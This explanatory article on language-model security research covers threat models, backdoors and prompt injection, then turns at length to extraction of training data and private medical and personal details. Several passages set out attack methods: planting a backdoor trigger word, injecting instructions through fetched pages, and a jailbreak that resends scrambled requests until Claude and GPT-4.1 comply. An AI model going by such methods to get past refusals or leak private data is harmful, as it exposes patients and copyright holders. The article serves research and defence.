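# Harms Studied in Language-Model Security Research: Leaked Private Data, Remote Code Execution and Generated Hate Speech

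## What does NLP security research study, and what does it mean by harm?

NLP security research is the study of attacks on language-processing models and of defences against them. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its models range from small email filters to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The field combines the older fields of cybersecurity, whose researchers think mostly about criminals, and NLP, whose researchers have thought more about social bias, misinformation and fair pay for the people who label data.

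*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes harms ranging from immediate misfortunes to systemic harms. The immediate ones include an attacker inverting a model to reveal private data, or using prompt injection to achieve remote code execution (running code of the attacker's choice on someone else's computer). The paper's example of a systemic harm is using large language models as a weapon to generate hate speech about a marginalised group.

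The phrase "harms of NLP security research" has two meanings, and both belong to the subject. It can mean the harms that researchers find, such as a leak of private text, or the harms they cause, for instance by publishing a working attack that criminals then use.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. It handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

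P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The product of a model's token probabilities matters for privacy. If a model gives each of 20 successive tokens a probability of 0.9, it has about a 12% chance of producing the whole run word for word. At 0.1 per token, the chance is one in a hundred billion billion. So when a model gives a long and otherwise unpredictable passage a probability near 12%, the passage was most likely in its training text.

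The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the model makes predictions on an immense collection of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) or reward the outputs that people prefer. They also use this stage to make the model refuse harmful requests.

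Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The user supplies a prompt and the model continues it. Most products put their own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text, and many add documents fetched from a database or the web. Private text can therefore be in the weights, retained from training, or in the prompt, where the software added it. An attacker needs different methods for each.

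Many systems also turn text into embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search tool can compare the lists to find a relevant document even when the document shares no words with the query.

A model is one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent is a system in which the model's output leads to action. The model writes a request to run a command or open a page, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This loop can repeat many times before a person looks at it.

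### Threat models and the three attack families

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines terms for each part.

An attacker may want to stop other people from using a system (an attack on availability), make it produce outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), or get at restricted information (privacy). Attackers of systems that generate text may have a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting past the owner's restrictions. Some attackers can tamper with the training data or the weights, some can plant text in documents that the system will later read, and others can only send queries, as any customer can.

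Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and uses the public interface. Anything in between is gray-box. White-box attacks assume a lot, and researchers run them mainly to test a system against the worst case. They are more realistic than they sound, because some developers publish their models' weights. An attacker can search for a harmful string of text on such a model and then try it on a closed one, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the string can also work on the closed model.

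Lent and colleagues collected the 80 papers in their survey by searching an archive of NLP research for the word "security" together with terms for common attacks. Of these papers, 33 are on adversarial attacks, 33 on backdoors and 14 on data reconstruction.

An adversarial attack alters the input to a trained model to make it produce a wrong output. The change is often small, such as a synonym or a different letter, and a human reader may not notice it. For example, Xie and colleagues (2022), whose paper Lent and colleagues list, show that doctored tweets can make a model mispredict stock prices.

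A backdoor attack starts earlier, usually in the training data. Suppose an attacker slips junk messages into the training data for a spam filter, each containing the same odd word and labeled "harmless". The trained filter works normally, except that it lets through messages containing that word. The attacker has to reach the system twice, once to plant the trigger and once to use it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning by later users of the model.

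In data reconstruction, an attacker recovers text that was supposed to stay private. For example, a company might store its customers' messages as embeddings, assuming that these lists of numbers reveal nothing, and a thief who copies the lists might then rebuild the messages. Lent and colleagues count attacks on embeddings as data reconstruction, but in the NIST glossary the term covers only the recovery of a model's training data.

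### From classifiers to assistants

Many of the surveyed papers study models such as Google's BERT, which researchers have mostly used to sort text into categories. A fooled classifier gives a wrong label, which can be serious, but the damage depends entirely on how the label is used. Once companies turned language models into assistants and agents, prompt injection and the production of harmful content became central problems in the field.

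Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model through a single channel. The system prompt, the user's question and a fetched web page are combined into one sequence of tokens. If the page contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may treat it as one. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases that exploits a similar flaw. The attacker can type the order directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a web page, file or message that somebody else's assistant will read. With a plain chatbot, the result may be only a misleading answer. With an agent, the output can become a command that software executes without human oversight.

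Harmful content became a security matter when people began trying to get around models' refusals. Language models can write on almost any subject, including things their developers never wanted them to write, so developers trained them to refuse. An attempt to get around a refusal is called a jailbreak. Unlike in the usual security attack, the attacker is the system's own user, and the victim may be someone who has never used it.

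Both concerns have grown since. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international scientific meeting in May 2026, lists the increasing deployment of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse among the past year's key developments. Lent and colleagues did not include "prompt injection" or "jailbreak" in their search terms, so their sample is probably a better guide to the older attack families than to the newer problems, even though two of their three examples of harm come from the newer problems.

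### Flaw, attack, event and harm

Writing about security often fails to distinguish between flaws, attacks, events and harms. A flaw is a weakness in a system. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit the flaw. The event is what then happens, such as the system printing a secret or running a command. The harm is what a person or group suffers as a result.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a family doctor once recorded a patient's HIV diagnosis. The practice's software lets staff copy old text into each new note, so the same line reappears over the years. Someone then trains a language model on the practice's records to help doctors write notes.

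The flaw is that the model has memorised the line, which repetition makes more likely. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from its training notes across 10,000 outputs.

The attack needs no technical skill. A relative who has seen an appointment reminder types in the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location, formatted like the top of a clinical note. The model then continues the text. The event is the mention of HIV in that continuation. The harm comes later, perhaps when the relative tells the patient's employer and the patient loses their job.

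Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested the middle of this chain. They further trained a model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, then gave it just those five details about a patient. It reproduced text from that patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs. The outputs also separated patients with an HIV diagnosis from patients without one, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for abortion was 0.91. When the prompt held only public facts, such as age, occupation and marital status, the model did no better than chance. The attack was black-box throughout, so the difference came from the attacker's knowledge of the patient, which the white-to-black scale does not measure.

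The researchers behind these figures wanted an upper bound on the harm, so they trained only on data from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. The harms they name, including discrimination in insurance and employment and violence between people who know each other, come from earlier literature on the disclosure of health information. The same consequences can reasonably be expected when a language model is the source, but this experiment measured only disclosure.

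The steps in this chain don't always occur together. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the tokens matching a patient's notes were template text, such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". The model had memorised this text, but repeating it reveals little or nothing about the patient. A model can also reveal a diagnosis by naming a medicine, without copying any of the original note. An attacker isn't necessary either, since one of the definitions of a vulnerability that NIST collects covers weaknesses that someone triggers by accident. For example, a doctor drafting a note for one patient might see another's diagnosis. And if the model makes up a diagnosis and the relative believes it, the patient can lose the job even though no data has leaked.

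The line between an event and the harm it causes depends partly on definition. *Name it to tame it*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Those rights include legal ones, and US law forbids the unauthorised disclosure of health records. On this definition, the patient may already have been harmed when the relative reads the diagnosis, whatever the employer does. Someone who counts only tangible losses would say the harm occurs when the employer dismisses the patient.

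Security specialists use "incident" more loosely than the OECD does. They can count a breach of a system's security policy as an incident even if it has no victim, so tallies of security incidents and of AI incidents in the OECD sense cover different things.

The same four steps fit remote code execution well. The flaw is that the model receives instructions and data through a single channel, the attack is a planted instruction, and the event is the attacker's code running. The harm depends on the machine, and could range from none on a disposable test computer to a great deal on a hospital's server.

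Hate speech fits the usual security terms less neatly than leaked data or remote code execution. A model writes abuse with the same ability it uses to write everything else, so "flaw" is an awkward word for it, unless it refers to the model's failure to refuse. If a user simply asks and the model complies, there may be no attack in the technical sense. The harm is also harder to trace to a single event, because thousands of posts can together harm a group even if no single post does measurable damage.

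## Can training text be recovered from a language model?

Some training text can be recovered. Using only prompts, researchers have extracted email signatures, computer code and nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from models. Measuring how much a given model has memorised is harder, because a model can also produce a real sentence by predicting likely words. Loose terminology adds to the difficulty, since many papers call this attack "model inversion", a term that originally meant something else.

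### Inversion, membership inference and extraction

Model inversion began in medicine. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a formula that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from details such as age, height and two genes. An attacker who has the formula and knows a patient's dose and background can use them to guess the patient's genes. The attacker tries each possible gene variant in the formula, compares the predicted dose with the real one, gives extra weight to common variants and picks the best fit. For one gene, this gave the right answer up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing without the formula.

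This attack, which doesn't copy anyone's record, was only about 4% more accurate for patients whose data was used to build the formula than for other patients. Most of the leak therefore came from the real link between genes and dose.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the idea to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). Starting from a person's name, they adjusted an image until the system was as confident as possible that it showed that person. The resulting images were imperfect, but people shown those from the most vulnerable of three systems picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time.

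A membership inference attack tests only whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes how to train a second model to distinguish the target model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on new ones. If the target was trained on an HIV clinic's records, revealing that a person's record was among them is damaging by itself.

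*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes training-data extraction, which recovers exact training text, from model inversion, which recovers a "fuzzy" likeness. The difference matters for passwords and social security numbers, which a thief can use only if they are exact.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists the three attacks separately, but Lent and colleagues write about inverting a model to reveal private data, which could mean any attack that gets such data out. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) classifies Fredrikson's work as data extraction and describes it as reconstructing images of patients from a medical model, which seems to merge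 the warfarin study with the one on faces.

*Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3* (Sivashanmugam, 2025) describes an attempt at extraction, though it uses the term "model inversion". Sivashanmugam gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the prompts "account number:", "my password is:" and "my email id:". The model continued them with a bank's name and post office box, something that looked like a password, and an email address for someone called Vishal, along with a phone number and a LinkedIn address. Sivashanmugam searched for these on Google and found that the bank does have that box number and that the LinkedIn address led to a real person.

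The bank's address probably came from the training data, since a model is unlikely to guess the right box number and businesses print their addresses on many web pages. It is much less clear whether the other outputs did. Vishal is a common first name and LinkedIn profile addresses are often built from people's names, so an invented one could easily lead to a real person. The paper does not report that the email address or phone number belonged to the person on LinkedIn, or that anyone traced the password. A simple and useful control would have been to make up some profile addresses from common names and count how many led to real profiles.

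### Why models memorise

Carlini and colleagues point out that a model would best predict its training text by memorising what follows every passage.

A large language model can store some passages word for word even if, on average, it does about equally well on its training text and on new text. Many researchers assumed that large models memorised very little because they associated memorisation with overfitting, which is when a model does much better on its training text than on new text. Large models are trained on so much text, often only once, that this gap almost disappears. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average prediction error was only about 10% lower on training text.

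Al Sahili and colleagues cite earlier research by Carlini and others, which found that a larger model, more repetition in the training data and a longer prompt each increase memorisation.

The effect of size is clear in Meta's LLaMA models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, generated a billion tokens from each model they tested and counted the distinct 50-token strings that also appeared in a huge collection of web text. The LLaMA model with 7 billion weights produced about 630,000 of these strings, and the one with 65 billion produced 2.9 million. Longer training also increased the number, which is a privacy concern because developers like to train small models for a long time to reach a given quality at a lower running cost.

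Repetition makes a passage more likely to be memorised because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction, but it isn't strictly necessary. Carlini and colleagues extracted strings that appeared in only one document, although some may have been repeated within it. Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't always help much either. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of the Pythia model, and the one trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more distinct memorised strings (1.31 million against 1.28 million).

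A longer prompt makes training text easier to recover because it narrows down what can come next. "Dear Sir" could begin many letters, but fifty tokens from the middle of one letter probably occur nowhere else. An attacker who already has part of a document is therefore much more likely to recover the rest.

### How researchers measure extraction

The usual test uses 100 tokens of known training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix). In the simplest version, the software always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so each test gives a yes or a no. Nasr and colleagues report that many language models reproduce the suffix for roughly 1% of their training data.

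A more informative method is to calculate the probability of the suffix given the prefix, which is again the product of the token probabilities. Researchers can do this without generating any text, by running the model once over the whole passage and reading off the probability it gave to each suffix token.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After one prefix from the novel, a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights produces the exact 50-token suffix with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven. That works out to about 96% per token.

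The greedy test misses this passage because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book. That continuation has a probability of 0.1477, and a third near-copy has 0.0671. Together the three make up about 36%, which is a fairer measure of the risk, since someone's address is still exposed if a comma is misplaced. In tests of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, counting near-copies raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

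These tests assume that the attacker already has the prefix. Nasr and colleagues call text "discoverable" if a model reproduces it under this condition. They reserve "extractable" for text that an attacker can get without access to the training data.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 without knowing what was in its training data. They generated a large amount of text and looked for passages to which GPT-2 gave a surprisingly high probability. They judged this against a baseline, such as the probability a second language model gave the passage or how far a file-compression program could shrink it. Without a baseline, an attacker would mostly find dull text that is easy for any model to predict, such as one phrase repeated many times.

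"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" selected 1,800 passages of GPT-2's output that seemed likely to be memorized and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that more than 600 were word-for-word training text. Of the passages selected by the best combination of methods, 67% were training text. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all of which were already public.

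Nasr and colleagues estimate that the six hundred passages make up about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, far below the 1% that models typically reproduce when researchers supply the prefix. Either attackers could not get the model to output most of the text it had memorised, or they did and failed to recognise it.

Nasr and colleagues ran much the same attack as Carlini and colleagues on nine models whose training data is public, using random five-token snippets of Wikipedia as prompts. They found between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorised strings per model, mostly because they could search the training data automatically. Carlini and colleagues had checked candidates by hand, with web searches.

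Nasr and colleagues counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long. To choose that length, they looked at news articles written after the training data was collected. Apart from direct quotations, the longest overlap with that data was 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

At first ChatGPT seemed much safer, because only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a match. Then the researchers found that a certain repetitive request could push it out of its conversational style, and that some of the text that followed was training data. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. These outputs came from the attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users saw such details.

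The true number of matches was probably higher, because the researchers didn't have ChatGPT's training data and compared its output with nine terabytes of web text instead. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in their own collection.

The trick worked on ChatGPT but not on the other commercial models tested. Post-training had taught ChatGPT to behave like an assistant, which hid the memorised text from casual users but left it in the weights. The same is probably true of other models trained this way.

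Membership inference has helped attackers little in recovering training text. Al Sahili and colleagues generated several continuations of each prefix and tried to identify the one from the training data using various membership scores. Most scores did about as well as choosing the most probable continuation, and the best did only slightly better.

### Whole books from commercial models

The longest texts extracted so far are novels. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that sends many scrambled versions of the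 request until the model complies with one.

They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that came in the same order as in the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation stage | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
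| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more of the book than its 4% score shows. Even 4% of this novel is about 3,200 words.

*Harry Potter* was also an unusually good target. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by another model, yet most of their attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. They recovered almost the entire text of four books, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Famous books like these are copied and quoted all over the web, so the results are a poor guide to whether a phone number that appeared online once could be recovered.

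The researchers could not see the companies' training data, so they relied on the length of the matches. The longest match was 9,070 words, from Gemini. They also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not get any of them past the opening. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and plot but different wording, the researchers did not count any of that text.

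### When does a match show memorisation?

A model would not reproduce 9,000 words of a novel by chance, but a match of ten or twenty tokens is much weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that researchers should always check how often the same extraction procedure reproduces text the model cannot have seen.

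One method for detecting memorisation searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treats the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it finds such a prompt for the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues found that it works just as well for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that.

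Their alternative is a matched comparison. The researchers collect N control passages that resemble the suspected training passages in source, format and length, but that are not in the training data. They score each control and each suspected passage in the same way, for example by the probability of the suffix. A suspected passage then gets a conformal p-value, a measure based on its rank among the controls:

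p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The 1 in the top line counts the passage itself. An ordinary unseen passage would be equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it would rarely rank very high. With 99 controls, for instance, there are 100 scores, and an unseen passage has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top five. A researcher who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can therefore call a passage memorised if no more than four controls match or beat it.

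The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so anyone who tests thousands should expect some false positives. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might have led the model to reproduce it.

### A worked example: OLMo 2 on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with a 50-token prefix from each passage. In the first test, the model had to reproduce the next 10 tokens exactly, using greedy decoding.

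It did so for 7.54% of the training passages, or 377 of them. A researcher without controls would report that as the extraction rate. But the model also reproduced some of the controls. The p-value of any reproduced passage came to 1.84%, which corresponds to 91 controls:

(1 + 91) / 5,001 = 1.84%

The test flags 1.84% of passages that the model can't have memorised. At that rate, good guessing alone would produce about 92 matches among the 5,000 training passages, so roughly a quarter of the 377 apparent extractions are false positives. Subtracting them leaves 5.7% of passages, which is a better estimate of memorisation than the original 7.54%. The comparison cannot show which of the matches were guesses.

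With a little luck, a good model can guess the ten tokens that follow "was born in the small town of", but guessing fifty tokens is much harder. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the control rate fell to 0.04%. That control rate reflects one reproduced control plus the 1 in the formula, and the reproduced control turned out to contain text from the training data.

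The shorter test therefore gives a higher headline figure but weaker evidence of memorisation. When the researchers used probabilities instead of a yes-or-no result, and allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they could show memorisation for 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

### Memorised passages that nobody can sample

Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. They paired each of four books from its training data with a newer book by the same author as a control. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping* and removed its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, which the model had probably seen. They moved a window through both books, calculated the probability of each 50-token suffix, and used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

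A passage counted as memorised if the model's probability of producing it exceeded a threshold, and the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Each is the product of 50 token probabilities, so 10⁻²¹ works out at about 38% per token. Ordinary prose is too unpredictable for a model to sustain that for 50 tokens in a row. In the newer books, none of the author's own new sentences exceeded the threshold. Windows that exceeded it covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically none of a thriller called *Killer Instinct*.

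These thresholds are less rigorous than the Wikipedia result because each is based on one control book and has no guaranteed false-positive rate. But the finding doesn't depend on passages that barely pass, since 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counts as memorised with a threshold 100,000 times higher.

No attacker could get most of this text by sampling. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with probability 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers estimate that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word. They propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it.

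The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% is mostly good for privacy. But an attacker who has the weights and already suspects what a passage says doesn't need to sample it. They can calculate its probability and check whether it is suspiciously high, which is again membership inference.

In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics. An English court decided that year that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

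### The objection that reproduction proves nothing

Some people dismiss all such results because a language model picks its tokens partly at random and so might reproduce a text by chance, as a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce Shakespeare. A more serious version of this objection is that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete real text word for word without having been trained on it. Cooper and colleagues attribute this argument to Liu and colleagues (2025) and Morris and colleagues (2025).

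The matched comparison addresses both versions. If a model reproduces unseen text as easily as training text, the controls score high, the threshold rises and no passage counts as memorised. For example, when researchers ask a model to repeat a passage they have given it, it copies training text and new text equally well, so the test finds no memorisation. If training passages do far better than the controls, luck is a poor explanation, because lucky guesses would have to fall mostly on passages that happened to be in the training data. Cooper and colleagues add that some of the supposedly unseen text in the rival studies had near-duplicates in the training data.

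This reply depends on good controls, and bad controls have misled researchers before. Al Sahili and colleagues describe several membership inference attacks that looked impressive on tests in which the training texts were older than the other texts. A simple word-counting program could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly without using the language model.

It would also help if other groups repeated the work, because much of this evidence comes from one circle of collaborators. A. Feder Cooper co-wrote the ChatGPT study, the book study and the matched comparison. For some texts, no proper control exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as a control, so researchers can only compare the existing ones with other detective fiction and disclose that they did so.

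## When can a model reveal private facts about a particular person?

A model reveals a private fact when someone learns something sensitive from its output and knows who it is about. Word-for-word copying is a poor indicator of this, because copied text can be harmless boilerplate and a model can reveal a diagnosis in new words.

The harm depends on how sensitive the fact is, whether the reader can link it to an identifiable person, and what the reader already knew. An attacker needs to know something about a person to write a prompt that singles them out, but an attacker who already knows a great deal has less left to learn. For example, a husband who has seen the HIV medicine in the bathroom cabinet learns little from a model that reveals his spouse's diagnosis. The most worrying attacks are therefore those that let someone who knows only a few ordinary details about a person learn a highly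 sensitive fact.

### Medical notes and what the attacker knows

Ronaghi and colleagues, whose medical model reproduced patients' notes from appointment details, also measured what attackers could get with more or less information. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three passes through about a billion tokens of notes from 192 American family practices. Then they had it write a new note for each test patient from six kinds of prompt. GPT-5 judged whether each note attributed a given sensitive diagnosis to the patient.

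HIV and abortion leaked most. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance:

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | HIV | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus the name | An acquaintance | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus some of the patient's medicines | A pharmacist or carer | 0.67 | 0.62 |
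| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor, practice location | A relative or billing clerk | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Appointment details plus the reason for the visit | Someone with part of a leaked note | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus the doctor's account of the illness | Someone with more of the note | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The researchers removed medicines that would give the diagnosis away, and left out patients whose note fragments mentioned it.

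AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis as more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Here each note gives only a yes or no, so the score is the average of the share of patients with the diagnosis whom the model gets right and the share of patients without it whom the model gets right.

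The scores cover only notes that indicate whether the patient has the diagnosis. With appointment details, that was 62 of 200 notes for HIV and 76 of 200 for abortion. The published figures are consistent with the model correctly naming HIV for 31 patients and wrongly naming it for none. The test group contained 91 patients with HIV, so the attacker would have learned the diagnosis of about one in three. The same calculation for abortion gives 58 of 101 patients, with one false positive. This is still a very serious leak, although both shares are lower than the nine in ten that an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest.

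Nearly all the HIV and abortion diagnoses that the model named were correct, but about half of the test patients had the condition in question. In the full training set, only about 1% of patients had HIV. Suppose an attacker tried 10,000 of those patients, and the model named HIV for a third of those who had it and 1% of those who didn't, a false-positive rate that the test was too small to rule out. The attacker would get about 33 true disclosures and 99 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

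As a judge, GPT-5 also tended to treat a symptom, such as shortness of breath, as proof of a diagnosis, such as anxiety. Reviewers rechecked 1,084 positive verdicts that rested on symptoms alone and overturned 890. The published scores include these corrections, but anyone who reuses the method without human review would greatly overstate how much private data leaks.

### Did the model remember or guess?

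A model can sometimes guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex without having seen that patient's notes. To separate guessing from memory, Ronaghi and colleagues assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half were in the training data and half were not, and about half of each set had the diagnosis. The researchers matched the four resulting groups, of about 100 patients each, on age, sex and number of notes.

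Given only public facts, the model did no better on patients from its training data than on other patients. Given appointment details, its HIV score was 0.32 higher for patients in the training data, and the other patients scored at about chance. The gap for abortion was 0.29, but some of the model's success there was probably still guessing, since patients it had never seen scored about 0.62. The HIV groups were less well matched on sex than the rest, so the HIV gap is slightly less certain than it looks.

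The prompt format may partly explain the jump between the medicines row and the appointment row. The prompts with public facts described the patient and ended with "patient note:". The appointment prompts imitated the top of a real note, a layout that appeared hundreds of thousands of times in the model's training data. An attacker would need to know or guess that layout as well as the patient's details.

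### How much of the copied text is private?

Ronaghi and colleagues counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's own notes. By this measure, 4.8% of the average output was copied when the attacker had only public facts, and 85.6% when the attacker had the most information. When the attacker had appointment details, outputs that contained copied text drew on an average of 2.81 different notes. The details of one visit could therefore lead the model to reproduce text from earlier visits.

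Template text made up 36% of the tokens copied in response to appointment details, but about 87.5% of those copied in the section of the notes that lists symptoms by body system. Of all copied passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

Text that appears in many patients' notes can still be private. "Major depressive disorder, single episode" is a stock phrase, but in a note about a named patient it reveals a diagnosis. The share of text that comes from templates is therefore a better correction to the headline figure than the share found in several patients' notes.

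Training only on patients with sensitive diagnoses makes each disclosure more serious, but it does not obviously make the model copy more. Other choices, including making three passes over notes that still contained names, may well have raised the rate of copying. The model also had no post-training. Post-training might have suppressed the copying or, as the researchers point out, made the model more likely to answer an attacker's questions.

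### Personal details in small training sets

Many companies fine-tune a model on a much smaller collection, such as customers' conversations with a help service. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested whether an attacker could recover personal details from models trained this way. The researchers took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned them to invented people, so that nobody's real details were at risk. A language model then added further exchanges, such as one where the assistant drafts an email to a doctor that includes the user's date of birth. Each invented person appeared in fewer than three conversations on average.

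In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and tried to recover each person's city, email address and date of birth. The attacker always knew the person's name, and sometimes knew more, up to their whole record with the personal details removed.

The obvious attack is to ask the model to complete a sentence such as "The city of this person is" and take the most probable answers. This tends to produce big cities, whoever the person is. Furukawa and Oprea corrected for the model's general preferences by scoring each candidate answer as

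score = log P(answer | prompt about the person) − log P(answer | generic prompt)

Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 4% after both the prompt with the person's name and the generic prompt, so Chicago's score is zero. A small town that gets 0.5% after the person's name but only 0.01% after the generic prompt scores log 50, or about 3.9, and ranks above Chicago. The researchers' program also searched more widely than usual so that it would not discard a correct answer just because its first token had a low probability.

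The results for cities in the medical data, with 50 guesses per person, were:

| What the attacker knows besides the name | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Age, gender and similar facts | 12.4% | 20.9% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% |
| The usual subject and format of the conversations | 7.6% | 22.3% |
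| The whole record without personal details | 8.0% | 22.6% |

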